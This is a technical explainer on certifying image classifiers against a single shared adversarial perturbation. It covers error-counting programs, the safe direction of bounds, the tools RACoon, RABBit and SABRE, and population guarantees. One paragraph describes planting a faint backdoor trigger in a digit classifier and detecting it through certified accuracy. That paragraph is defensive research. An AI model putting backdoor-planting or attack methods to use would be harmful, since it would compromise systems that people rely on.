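A second proof that W = 2 uses only small linear programs. Banerjee and Singh test whether one perturbation can cause errors on a whole group of inputs by minimising a number t that is at least as large as every margin in the group. If the optimum is positive, every δ leaves at least one margin positive, so no δ causes errors on the whole group. For inputs 1 and 2 the constraints are 0.5 + δ ≤ t and 0.4 − δ ≤ t, and the optimum is t = 0.45 at δ = −0.05. The optimum is 0.65 for inputs 1 and 3, 0.65 for inputs 2 and 4, and 0.85 for inputs 3 and 4. Any three of the four inputs include at least one of these four pairs, so no δ causes three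 errors. Since δ = 1 causes two, the maximum is exactly 2.

### Why separate counting can only overstate the damage

The gap between 4 and 2 is an instance of a general inequality:

max_δ Σᵢ cᵢ(δ) ≤ Σᵢ max_δ cᵢ(δ)

The left side is W, the most errors that one shared perturbation causes. The right side is the number of inputs on which at least one perturbation causes an error. To prove this, let δ* be a perturbation that attains W. For each input i, cᵢ(δ*) is at most the maximum of cᵢ over Δ. Adding these n bounds gives the inequality.

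The two sides are equal exactly when a single δ causes an error on every input that has any successful attack. This holds for a batch of inputs 2 and 3, since δ = 1 succeeds on both, and for any batch with at most one vulnerable input. Otherwise, sample-wise counting gives a valid upper bound that is larger than W.

Results for separate inputs therefore apply to shared perturbations without further computation. For example, at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, a single shared perturbation can cause errors on at most the 4.38% of digit images for which Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples. This bound holds only if the shared attack also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, as their program required. If adding δ pushes a pixel to 1.05, the altered image is outside the set they checked.

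Ordinary adversarial accuracy, as Tjeng and colleagues define it, is the share of a test set that no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify. Computing it does not require a joint program, because each input has its own perturbation δᵢ and no constraint links the perturbations of different inputs. The total number of errors is a sum of terms that share no variables, so maximising each term separately maximises the sum. As *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) notes, a user with enough computers can solve the separate problems in parallel.

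Solving an exact program separately for each input greatly reduces the search space. For 100 inputs with 20 unstable neurons each, separate programs have at most 100 × 2²⁰, or about 10⁸, combinations of neuron states in total. A joint program has 2,000 binary variables for the neurons alone, which allow up to 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², combinations. A solver never lists them all, but the difference is why separate verification is preferable wherever the threat model allows a separate perturbation for each input.

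### Splitting a large set into batches

An intermediate method splits the dataset into batches, finds the maximum for each batch and adds the results. Xu and Singh prove that this sum is never below the maximum for the whole dataset, because the perturbation that is worst for the whole dataset cannot cause more errors in any batch than that batch's own maximum. Batches of one input give the sample-wise count, and a single batch gives W.

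The choice of batches can matter as much as their size. With inputs 1 and 4 in one batch and inputs 2 and 3 in the other, each batch has a maximum of 2, and the sum is 4, no better than the sample-wise count. With inputs 1 and 2 in one batch and inputs 3 and 4 in the other, each maximum is 1, and the sum is 2, which equals W. A batch tightens the limit only if it contains inputs whose successful perturbations conflict. Merging two batches never raises the sum and can lower it.

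The theorem also helps interpret averages over batches. For one digit classifier at radius 0.2, Banerjee and Singh guarantee an average accuracy of 93.5% over ten random batches of 20 images, which amounts to 187 correct predictions out of 200. A single perturbation applied to all 200 images therefore leaves at least 187 correct, counting an image twice if it appears in two batches. Xu and Singh use such averages because they consider it infeasible to verify a whole dataset exactly against one perturbation.

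For the minimum, the inequality is reversed:

Σᵢ min_δ cᵢ(δ) ≤ min_δ Σᵢ cᵢ(δ)

The left side counts the inputs that the network misclassifies under every allowed perturbation. B can be higher, because avoiding an error on one input may cause an error on another. If we add a fifth input with margin −0.5 + δ to the original four, the network misclassifies it when δ ≤ 0.5 and misclassifies input 2 when δ ≥ 0.4. Every δ therefore gives at least one error, and B = 1. No input is misclassified for every δ, so the left side is 0.

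### The safe direction of approximation

Replacing each margin with a lower bound can add false errors to the count but never hides real ones. An upper bound on the margin has the opposite effect: it can hide real errors but never adds false ones. Let E_L(δ) be the count with lower bounds and E_U(δ) the count with upper bounds. Then E_U(δ) ≤ E(δ) ≤ E_L(δ) for every δ, and the maxima and minima keep the same order:

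- max E_U ≤ W ≤ max E_L
- min E_U ≤ B ≤ min E_L

A robustness guarantee needs an upper limit on W, so a program that maximises errors must use lower bounds on the margins. Proving that at least a certain number of errors must occur requires a lower limit on B, so a program that minimises errors must use upper bounds on the margins.

An example with a single input and one neuron shows what happens otherwise. Let δ lie between −1 and 1, let the neuron's output be y = max(0, δ), and let the margin be 0.3 + 0.5δ − y. The margin equals 0.3 − 0.5|δ|, so the network is correct for |δ| < 0.6 and wrong otherwise. The true values are W = 1 and B = 0.

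The line 0.5δ + 0.5 lies on or above y over the whole range, and the line 0.5δ lies on or below it. Substituting the upper line for y gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin, and substituting the lower line gives an upper bound of 0.3. Both bounds are constant, so neither count depends on δ.

| Margin used | Maximum errors | Minimum errors |
|---|---|---|
| True margin, 0.3 − 0.5\|δ\| | 1 | 0 |
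| Lower bound, −0.2 | 1 | **1 (false floor)** |
| Upper bound, 0.3 | **0 (false guarantee)** | 0 |

With the upper bound, maximising errors gives 0, which certifies the input as robust even though δ = 1 makes the network misclassify it. With the lower bound, minimising errors gives 1, which implies that every allowed perturbation causes an error even though δ = 0 causes none. In a batch of 20 copies of this input, each result would be off by 20. Running the solver longer would not correct either result, because the solver already finds the exact optimum of an incorrect program.

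The mistake is easy to make because robustness tools normally compute lower bounds on margins. To get an upper bound on f_c − f_k, a user can use the same tool to compute a lower bound on f_k − f_c and reverse its sign. The user can also make the margin a variable that must lie between its two bounds. Maximising errors then pushes the variable down to the lower bound, minimising errors pushes it up to the upper bound, and both results are safe.

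Banerjee and Singh prove by contradiction that the program's minimum number of correct predictions is never higher than the true minimum. If it were higher, then at the true worst δ the program would count as correct some input that the network misclassifies. But that input's margin is negative, so every lower bound on it is also negative, and the program would count the input as wrong. The proof also covers several lower bounds on the same margin, since none of them exceeds the true value.

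The bounds that fail as certificates still give limits on W and B. If a program maximises errors using upper bounds on the margins, every error it counts is real, so its δ is a confirmed attack and gives a lower limit on W. If a program minimises errors using lower bounds on the margins, every input it counts as correct is correct, so its δ gives an upper limit on B.

A positive κ in the constraints for the minimum can push the result above B, so κ = 0 is the safe choice for a certified lower bound. Ties may then lower the reported minimum, but the bound remains valid.

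Enlarging the perturbation set Δ, by contrast, is safe for both problems, because it can only raise the maximum and lower the minimum. This weakens both certificates without making them false. Shrinking Δ, for example by testing only a grid of perturbations, can invalidate both. In the four-input example, a grid with δ = −0.7, 0 and 0.7 would give a maximum of 1 instead of 2.

A safe approximation can still be too loose to be useful. Zeng and colleagues tested a conventionally trained image classifier at an L-infinity radius of 16/255. Three attacks lowered its accuracy from 99.03% to 98.62% at worst, but the certificate guaranteed only 0.33%. The true worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere between those last two figures. When the same architecture was trained to have tight interval bounds, its lowest accuracy under attack was 98.59% and the certificate guaranteed 95.66%. The two networks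 performed almost equally well under attack, so the first network's low certificate is not evidence that it is easy to attack.

### The smallest radius that causes k errors

A program can fix the number of errors and minimize the radius, instead of fixing the radius and counting errors. Let W(ε) be the maximum number of errors when Δ is the ball of radius ε, and let r_k be the smallest ε for which W(ε) is at least k. Every perturbation smaller than r_k then causes fewer than k errors. This extends the minimum-distance problem to a batch, since for a batch of one and k = 1, r₁ is the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

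For L-infinity perturbations, the program keeps the constraints for maximising errors, adds c₁ + … + c_n ≥ k and −ε ≤ δ_j ≤ ε for every feature j, and minimises ε.

The minimum is a robustness guarantee because the program searches for the easiest successful attack. The same is true of the minimum number of changed pixels that causes an error. The program needs an upper limit on ε, and the constants M_ij and any linear bounds on the margins must be valid up to that limit. Lower bounds on the margins are again the safe choice, because they can underestimate r_k but never overestimate it.

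In the four-input example, the radius depends strongly on whether the inputs share δ.

| Errors required | Smallest radius with separate perturbations | Smallest radius with one shared δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | none |
| 4 | 0.9 | none |

With separate perturbations, a radius of 0.5 is enough to misclassify inputs 1 and 2. A shared δ cannot misclassify both, because input 1 is misclassified only when δ is negative and input 2 only when it is positive. With a shared δ, the smallest radius that allows two errors is 0.8, where δ = 0.8 misclassifies inputs 2 and 3. Three errors would require δ to be both negative and positive, so no radius allows them, even beyond 1, as long as the margins keep the same formulas.

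W(ε) never falls as ε grows, since a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. For the same reason, B(ε) never rises. This monotonicity makes bisection possible. The search starts with one radius at which fewer than k errors are possible and another at which k errors are possible, tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains r_k. For k = 2, starting from 0 and 1, the first four steps are:

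1. At ε = 0.5 the maximum is 1, so r₂ is above 0.5.
2. At ε = 0.75 the maximum is 1, so r₂ is above 0.75.
3. At ε = 0.875 the maximum is 2, so r₂ is at most 0.875.
4. At ε = 0.8125 the maximum is 2, so r₂ is at most 0.8125.

The true value, 0.8, lies between 0.75 and 0.8125. Each further test halves the interval, and ten tests in total reduce its width below 0.001. The lower end is the certified radius, and the test at the upper end found a perturbation that causes k errors.

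A test only has to determine whether some δ causes at least k errors, not find the exact value of W(ε). Xu and Singh call such a δ a k-common perturbation. Every k-common perturbation is also (k − 1)-common, so bisection works on k as well. At a fixed radius, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find W for a batch of 100 inputs.

With linear bounds, a tool that recomputes its bounds for each radius may certify that there are fewer than k errors at radius 0.6 but fail to do so at 0.5. The certificate at 0.6 covers every smaller radius, including 0.5. However, a bisection that tests 0.5 first would move to smaller radii and never try 0.6. The radius it reports is valid but may not be the largest that the tool could certify.

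Attack algorithms often use the threshold form too. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the first method for finding universal perturbations, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The method goes through a sample of inputs one at a time, finding the smallest addition to the current δ that causes an error on each and projecting the result back into a ball of fixed radius. It stops once the share of errors on the sample reaches a chosen threshold. If that threshold corresponds to k errors, the δ it finds proves that r_k is at most the radius of the ball. If the method never reaches the threshold, r_k may still be smaller than the radius, because another search might succeed.

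The table assumes that the solver has found the true optimum. After a time-out, the solver bound takes the optimum's place in the certificate.

| Objective | Quantifier | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum errors W, or minimum correct predictions n − W | Every δ in Δ causes at most W errors | At least n − W predictions are correct under any one shared attack | Which predictions stay correct, or anything about inputs outside the batch |
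| Minimum errors B, or maximum correct predictions n − B | Every δ in Δ leaves at least B errors | No allowed perturbation brings the errors below B | Any limit on the damage; B = 0 shows only that one harmless δ exists |
| Sum of the maxima for separate inputs | For each input not counted, no δ in Δ causes an error | An upper limit on W, and which inputs are robust | That one shared δ causes that many errors |
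| Maximum errors with lower bounds on the margins | Every δ in Δ causes at most this many errors | An upper limit on W | That any attack causes that many errors |
| Minimum errors with upper bounds on the margins | Every δ in Δ leaves at least this many errors | A lower limit on B | That any perturbation leaves so few errors |
| Smallest radius r_k for k errors | Every δ smaller than r_k causes fewer than k errors | A guarantee for all radii below r_k | How far the errors exceed k at larger radii |

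## Counting the inputs that one shared perturbation can fool

For a batch of 100 images and a network with thousands of neurons, an exact program for the maximum number of errors W is usually too large to solve, so published tools compute an upper limit on W instead. Most papers report this limit as certified accuracy, the share of the batch that provably stays correct whichever shared perturbation the adversary picks. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues published what they describe as the first such method. Later tools kept a similar final program and tightened the bounds that go into it.

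### Linear bounds in the shared perturbation

The method has two stages. The first uses auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation tool for single inputs. Such a tool normally treats the altered image x_i + δ as the variable. Zeng and colleagues hold the image x_i fixed and make δ the variable. For each input i and wrong class j, the tool then returns a vector a_ij and a constant b_ij such that

m_ij(δ) ≥ a_ij·δ + b_ij for every δ in the L-infinity ball of radius ε.

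Every bound refers to the same δ, so one MILP can contain them all. The second stage solves this MILP, which minimises the number of inputs whose linear bounds are all positive. Dividing the minimum by n gives the certified accuracy.

A sample-wise certificate can use the same bounds without the second stage. It replaces each bound with its minimum over the ball, and this minimum may occur at a different δ for each input.

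The MILP has no binary variables for the neurons, because they affect only the numbers a_ij and b_ij, which the tool computes before the solver starts. In the smallest digit classifier that Zeng and colleagues tested, the last two hidden layers contain 900 ReLUs. For 100 images, an exact program could need up to 90,000 binary variables for those two layers alone, whereas the program with linear bounds needs 1,000 in total.

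The method's weakness is that the tool bounds each input separately. The method accounts for all inputs sharing δ only in the second stage, when the bounds are already fixed.

### The first results

Zeng and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images. Each figure is an average over three runs with different random seeds, on 100 random samples.

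| Network | Data | Radius | Sample-wise | Shared δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-small | MNIST | 8/255 | 52.33% | 63.33% |
| Conv-4-layer | MNIST | 6/255 | 69.00% | 78.67% |
| Conv-4-layer, adversarial training | MNIST | 32/255 | 54.33% | 67.00% |
| Conv-big | MNIST | 6/255 | 6.67% | 8.67% |
| ResNet-2B, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 28.67% | 33.00% |
| ResNet-4B, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 51.00% | 54.67% |
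| ResNet-4B, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

For Conv-4-layer at 6/255, the joint program certifies about ten more images per hundred than the sample-wise method. The standard deviations across runs are 5.89 and 3.68 points, but they mainly reflect differences between batches. On any batch, with the same linear bounds, the joint program cannot certify fewer inputs.

The method stops working in the last row, where certified accuracy is 0%. This means that, at some single δ, no input in the batch has all its linear bounds positive. A linear bound must hold over the whole ball, so it can be negative at δ = 0 even when the network classifies the unaltered image correctly. If every input has such a bound, requiring a shared δ cannot improve the result.

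A certificate of 0% also gives little information about a network's accuracy under real attacks. At a radius of 80/255, the certificate was 0% for both a conventionally trained network and one trained against universal perturbations. The strongest of three attacks reduced the first network's accuracy to 26.46% and the second's only to 97.50%. One network in the comparison, whose training had tightened its interval bounds, had a positive certificate of 40.67%. Its accuracy under attack never fell below 94.83%.

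According to the captions, this comparison and a similar one at 16/255 use ResNet-4B on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the table above. At 16/255, an adversarially trained network has an ordinary accuracy of 98.88% and a certificate of 30.67%, while the certificate for ResNet-4B in the main results is already 0% at 3/255. The higher figures look more like a digit classifier's. They are still useful for comparing training methods, but citing them as CIFAR-10 results would be risky.

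Backdoor attacks also use a shared perturbation. The attacker alters the training data so that a fixed pattern, the trigger, changes the prediction for any image that contains it. Zeng and colleagues planted a faint trigger, with pixel changes of at most 5/255, in a digit classifier. Its certified accuracy fell sharply at radii below 5/255, much more than it did for the same network trained on clean data. With a conspicuous trigger that changed pixels by up to 255/255, the certificates of the poisoned and clean networks were indistinguishable. To expose conspicuous triggers as well, Zeng and colleagues adversarially trained ten networks on the suspect data and computed each class's certified accuracy on 100 images of random noise. The attacker's target class stood out with a high certificate, which rose with the share of poisoned training data.

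### Choosing the bounds for several inputs together

In 2024, Banerjee and Singh presented RACoon, a tool that considers inputs together rather than separately. It relies on the fact that two inputs have no common adversarial perturbation when, for every allowed δ, at least one of their two margins is positive. Each input may have its own successful attacks, as long as no single δ works on both.

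Linear lower bounds a₁·δ + b₁ and a₂·δ + b₂ on the two margins can prove this condition. Take weights λ₁ and λ₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so if the average of the bounds is positive for every δ, at least one margin is positive for every δ. Over an L-infinity ball, the smallest value of that average is

G = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ − ε Σ_p |λ₁a₁p + λ₂a₂p|,

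where p runs over the pixels. If one bound falls where the other rises, their coefficients have opposite signs and partly cancel. For the first two inputs of the four-input example, with margins 0.5 + δ and 0.4 − δ, equal weights give G = 0.45. This is the same value as the small linear program gave for that pair.

The formula matters because the bounds are adjustable. The line below an unstable ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the slope affects a_i and b_i. Tools for single inputs set the slopes to maximise each input's minimum separately. RACoon adjusts the slopes for all inputs in a group, together with the weights, to maximise G.

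When a line bounds a ReLU from below, the slope that works best for one input can be wrong for a pair of inputs. Let the shared perturbation δ lie between −1 and 1, and let y = max(0, δ + 0.5). Input A has margin y − 0.2, so the network misclassifies it when δ ≤ −0.3. Input B has margin 0.3 − δ, so the network misclassifies it when δ ≥ 0.3. No δ causes both errors. With slope α, the line below the ReLU is α(δ + 0.5).

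| Slope α | Lower bound for A | Minimum of that bound alone | Minimum over δ of the larger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | **−0.2** | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5δ + 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.13 |
| 1 | δ + 0.3 | −0.7 | **0.3** |

A single-input tool picks α = 0, because this gives the bound for A alone its highest minimum, −0.2. The bound for A is then negative everywhere, and at δ = 1 the bound for B is negative too, so the proof for the pair fails. With α = 1, the bound for A has a much lower minimum, but it is negative only when δ is below −0.3, where B is safe.

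RACoon searches for slopes and weights by gradient ascent, which may miss the best values. This does not affect soundness, since any allowed slopes and weights give a valid lower bound. Banerjee and Singh compared joint and separate refinement of the slopes on pairs of images for four networks. In all four cases, joint refinement proved that no common perturbation existed, while separate refinement failed to prove it.

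The same formula works for a group of any size, but the number of groups grows quickly. RACoon first removes the inputs that a single-input verifier proves robust. From the rest it selects those that came closest to being proved robust, usually no more than ten, and it refines only groups up to a chosen size. For example, ten inputs in groups of up to three give 175 groups. Multiple wrong classes also increase the work. Two inputs with nine wrong classes each have 81 combinations of margins, and RACoon refines only some of them. The final MILP contains all the linear bounds, including several for the same margin when an input belongs to several groups.

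Banerjee and Singh used batches of 20 images for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten random batches. They also ran Zeng and colleagues' method on the same tasks.

| Network and training | Data | Radius | Sample-wise | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, conventional | MNIST | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| ConvSmall, COLT | MNIST | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
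| ConvSmall, conventional | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| IBPMedium, interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| IBPSmall, interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

COLT is a training method designed to make networks easier to certify. In the last row, the average certificate rises from 1.7 to 3.9 images out of 10. The four networks trained with interval bounds gained between 11.5 and 22 points over the earlier method, while the two conventionally trained networks gained 3 and 6. RACoon took less than 12 seconds per batch on average, and the earlier method took less than 4.

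### Worst-case Hamming distance

When a two-class network classifies a list of n digit images under a shared perturbation, the worst-case Hamming distance is n minus the minimum number of correct predictions, which equals W for that list. Each image has only one wrong class, so the program needs only one binary variable per image.

Banerjee and Singh suggest studying how many inputs one shared perturbation can fool because a faulty input device, such as a defective scanner, could distort every digit in the same way. For one network at a radius of 0.3, they used RACoon to obtain an average limit of 3 misread digits out of 20, compared with 12 from sample-wise certification and 11 from the method of Zeng and colleagues. The improvement was much smaller for a conventionally trained network at a radius of 0.1, where RACoon lowered the limit from 18 to 16.

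The Hamming distance gives every digit the same weight, although misreading the first of 20 binary digits changes the number by 524,288 and misreading the last changes it by 1. Weighting each indicator variable by its digit's place value gives a limit on the change in the number. A misread 0 raises the number and a misread 1 lowers it, so some weights are negative. The constraints for maximising errors let the program leave out errors with negative weights, so the result is a valid upper limit on the increase but may be too high.

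### Adding branch and bound

RACoon computes its bounds once and never splits a neuron into its two cases. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) introduced RABBit, a tool that adds branching in two ways, called strong bounding and strong branching.

Strong bounding tries to prove that no single δ causes errors on every input in a group. It places copies of the network side by side, one per input, and splits ReLUs in any of the copies. In each subproblem, it adjusts the slopes, the weights λ and a multiplier for every split, so the bound reflects both the splits and the shared δ. If the bound is nonnegative in every subproblem, the group has no common adversarial perturbation. The final MILP then includes the constraint that the group's variables q_i, which equal 1 for correct predictions, sum to at least 1.

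In the four-input example, no single perturbation causes both inputs 1 and 2 to be misclassified, and the same is true of inputs 3 and 4. The constraints q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1 and q₃ + q₄ ≥ 1 alone prove that at least two of the four predictions stay correct.

The disadvantage of strong bounding is that the cases multiply across copies. Suppose there is time for 1,000 subproblems and the group has three inputs. If the splits are spread evenly, each input gets only about 10 cases, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, whereas branching on each input separately would allow about 333 cases per input.

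Strong branching keeps the vector a_ij from RACoon's joint refinement fixed and splits the neurons of one input at a time to find a larger constant b_ij for which the linear bound still holds. Each vector yields one improved bound, however many subproblems the splitting creates, so the final MILP does not grow. The shared δ still influences the result, because RACoon chose the vectors jointly for the whole group of inputs.

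RABBit applies strong branching first and then spends the remaining time on strong bounding. It considers groups drawn from the 10 most promising inputs for CIFAR-10 (1,023 possible groups) and the 24 most promising for MNIST (almost 17 million). It starts with the groups with the highest RACoon bounds and stops when time runs out.

The experiments used ten batches of 50 images for each of nine networks, excluding images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Every tool had a limit of 50 minutes per batch. Suresh and colleagues also included single-input tools that use branch and bound, such as α,β-CROWN, which do not account for the inputs sharing δ.

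| Network and training | Data | Radius | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon | Best single-input tool | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, conventional | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| ConvSmall, DiffAI | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| ConvBig, DiffAI | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 53.2% | 54.8% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| ConvSmall, conventional | MNIST | 0.07 | 60.0% | 60.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
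| ConvSmall, CITRUS | MNIST | 0.15 | 41.6% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

DiffAI and CITRUS are training methods for certifiability. Xu and Singh designed CITRUS specifically for universal perturbations.

On all nine networks, α,β-CROWN certified more than RACoon, even though α,β-CROWN allows the adversary a different perturbation for each image. On average, RACoon certified 57.6%, α,β-CROWN 68.8% and RABBit 73.2%. Branching alone can therefore achieve most of RABBit's improvement over RACoon. RABBit's advantage over the best single-input tool ranged from 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points, or 0.3 to 2.4 images in a batch of 50.

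The comparison partly reflects computing time, since RACoon finishes in seconds and the branching tools can use the full 50 minutes. RACoon's joint refinement is still valuable when a certificate is needed quickly. But a paper that shows a gain over sample-wise certification should compare against a single-input verifier with branching, because otherwise the gain may come from a weak baseline.

Suresh and colleagues found that the certified share rises with batch size, because a larger batch contains more groups of images that no single perturbation can fool together. The 39% for a batch of 10 and the 59.8% for a batch of 50 would therefore not be comparable even if the network and radius were the same.

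RABBit is sound but incomplete. If it could settle every group of inputs exactly, the constraints on the q_i would determine W, but 50 inputs form about 10¹⁵ groups, which is too many to check. Like the earlier tools, RABBit does not scale to networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### Splitting the difference between two runs

When the same network processes two inputs, each neuron has two incoming sums, x and x̂. SABRE, the tool Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues present in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), splits on the sign of the difference x − x̂, whereas RABBit splits on the sign of a single sum.

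Splitting on the sign of the difference between the sums x and x̂ tightens the linear relaxation. If x is at least x̂, the ReLU's output for x is at least its output for x̂, and the outputs differ by no more than the sums do. Suppose x − x̂ lies between −1 and 1. Without the split, the relaxation allows the outputs to differ by anything from −0.5 to 0.5 even when the sums are equal. After the split, it allows only equal outputs when the sums are equal.

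SABRE builds on RaVeN, the tool introduced in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). RaVeN, which is also the predecessor of RACoon, tracks linear constraints between several runs of a network at every layer. These constraints require a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and Suresh and colleagues compared RABBit with RaVeN only on batches of five inputs.

Fukuda and colleagues verify global robustness, which requires that whenever two inputs in a region differ by at most ε in every feature, a chosen output differs by no more than a set limit. This property involves two inputs and no count. They could not run RABBit on this property, so they wrote a comparison method that splits individual neurons in a similar way. The table gives the number of problems RaVeN solved and the number of additional problems each kind of splitting solved.

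| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Added by splitting individual neurons | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 93 | 204 |

SABRE more than doubled the number of additional solutions overall, but on CIFAR-10 it solved fewer problems than individual splitting. The shortfall came from the smallest distance between inputs, 1/256, where SABRE solved 5 problems and individual splitting solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and individual splitting solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues point to the large number of unstable neurons in the CIFAR-10 network, so each split has only a small effect when the inputs are very close. Splitting differences is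 also incomplete, because even when the sign of every difference is known, the outputs can still differ by anything between zero and the difference of the sums.

These results do not show that SABRE's splits would improve a count under a universal perturbation. In global robustness, the two inputs are close together and their difference can vary, whereas under a universal perturbation the inputs x₁ + δ and x₂ + δ always differ by exactly x₁ − x₂. The differences in the first layer are then known constants, so splitting them achieves nothing and any benefit must come from deeper layers. A batch of 50 images also has 1,225 pairs, each with its own differences.

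### From a batch to the population

A universal perturbation is meant to work on images that the attacker has not seen, but the certificate covers only the images in the batch. Theorem 2 of Zeng and colleagues extends the certificate to the population that the batch comes from.

Let U(δ) be the probability that the network correctly classifies a random input from the population after adding δ, and let Û(δ) be the share of the batch that it classifies correctly. Let C be the certified accuracy of the batch, and let δ* be the perturbation that minimises U. With probability at least 1 − ξ over the random choice of the batch, every allowed δ satisfies

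U(δ) ≥ U(δ*) ≥ Û(δ*) − t ≥ C − t.

The first inequality holds because δ* is the worst perturbation for the population. The last holds because C is a lower bound on the batch's accuracy under every allowed perturbation, including δ*. Only the middle inequality involves chance, because the batch may contain a larger share of inputs that withstand δ* than the population does.

The middle step is simple because δ* depends only on the network, the population and the perturbation set, so it is fixed, though unknown, before the batch is drawn. Whether each sampled input withstands δ* is therefore an independent yes-or-no outcome with the same probability. The proof needs only a single concentration bound, which limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to exceed its expected value, rather than a bound that holds for all the infinitely many perturbations at once.

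Zeng and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which gives t as the solution of

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

For ξ = 0.1 and n = 100, the right side is 0.04 × 2.303 = 0.0921. With 4t = 0.459, the left side is 1.459 × 0.3778 − 0.459, which is also 0.0921, so t is about 0.115.

| Inputs n | t for ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.115 |
| 200 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 |

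For Conv-4-layer at 6/255, a batch of 100 with the average certified accuracy of 78.67% would guarantee a population accuracy of about 67%. With 1,000 samples, Zeng and colleagues obtained a guarantee of 84.73% with at least 90% probability. Adding back the correction t gives a certified accuracy of about 88.2% for the larger batch. The larger batch gives a better guarantee because t is smaller and the certified accuracy is higher. The certified accuracy is higher because it is harder for one δ to cause errors on many different inputs.

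Several small programs can replace one large one, because the average certified accuracy of the batches is also a valid C for all the inputs combined. The correction t then depends on the total number of inputs. For example, RACoon's average of 93.5% over ten batches of 20 images guarantees a population accuracy of at least 85.5% with 90% confidence, if the 200 images are drawn independently.

The correction can also be smaller than in Theorem 2. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard concentration bound, gives t = √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)), which is 0.107 for n = 100 and 0.034 for n = 1,000. An exact binomial confidence limit gives an even smaller correction when the certificate is high. If 95 of 100 inputs are certifiably correct, this limit guarantees about 90.9% at the same confidence, compared with 83.5% from Theorem 2.

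In their proof, Zeng and colleagues count inputs that are *certifiably* correct at δ*, which requires each input's linear bounds to depend on that input alone. RACoon and RABBit don't meet this condition, because their bounds for one input depend on other inputs too. The chain above doesn't need the condition because it counts inputs that are actually correct, and it works with any sound lower limit C.

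The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the population to which the guarantee applies. Consecutive frames of one video are not independent, so a hundred of them may carry little more information than one. Photographs from one hospital give no guarantee for another hospital with different equipment. Suresh and colleagues left out misclassified images, so their percentages can extend only to images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. A larger sample reduces t, but it cannot correct these problems or tighten loose bounds on the margins.

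The solver chooses the perturbation δ_n, unlike δ*, after seeing the batch. For digit images, it can adjust 784 pixel values to suit those particular inputs. The outcomes at δ_n are therefore not independent, and the single concentration bound does not apply to them. The theorem still guarantees an accuracy of at least C − t under δ_n, as under every allowed perturbation, but it does not guarantee that δ_n causes nearly as many errors in the population as in the batch. Some of the batch errors may also not be real, because the program counts every input whose linear bounds fail. Running the network on new images with δ_n added addresses both problems, because δ_n is fixed before the images are drawn and the errors are counted from the network's actual outputs.

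## Counting changed predictions in graphs, poisoned training sets and ensembles

A universal perturbation links separate inputs. In other tasks, a classifier makes many predictions from a single object, such as labels for every pixel of a photograph, every word of a sentence or every node of a graph, which might represent research papers linked by citations. An attacker who wants to change many of these labels must do so by altering that one object within a single budget. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023, first published in 2021) expresses the attacker's problem as an integer program that contains no description of the network.

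### From single certificates to a joint count

Suppose each node of a graph has a list of attributes that are 0 or 1, for instance whether a certain word occurs in the paper. For now, the attacker may only add attributes, which means turning zeros into ones. The program needs four quantities:

- The *budget* r is the largest number of attributes the attacker may add in the whole graph.
- The variable b_m is the number of attributes the attacker adds at node m.
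- The *receptive field* of prediction n is the set of nodes that can influence it. The vector ψ(n) has a 1 for each of these nodes and a 0 for every other node, so b·ψ(n) is the number of additions inside the receptive field.
- The *smallest uncertifiable budget* p_n is the smallest number of additions for which an existing single-prediction certificate, the base certificate, no longer proves that prediction n stays the same.

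For a set T of target nodes, the program minimises |T| − Σ t_n, where the sum runs over the nodes in T, subject to:

- b·ψ(n) ≥ p_n t_n for every node n
- Σ_m b_m ≤ r
- every b_m is a whole number of at least 0, and every t_n is 0 or 1

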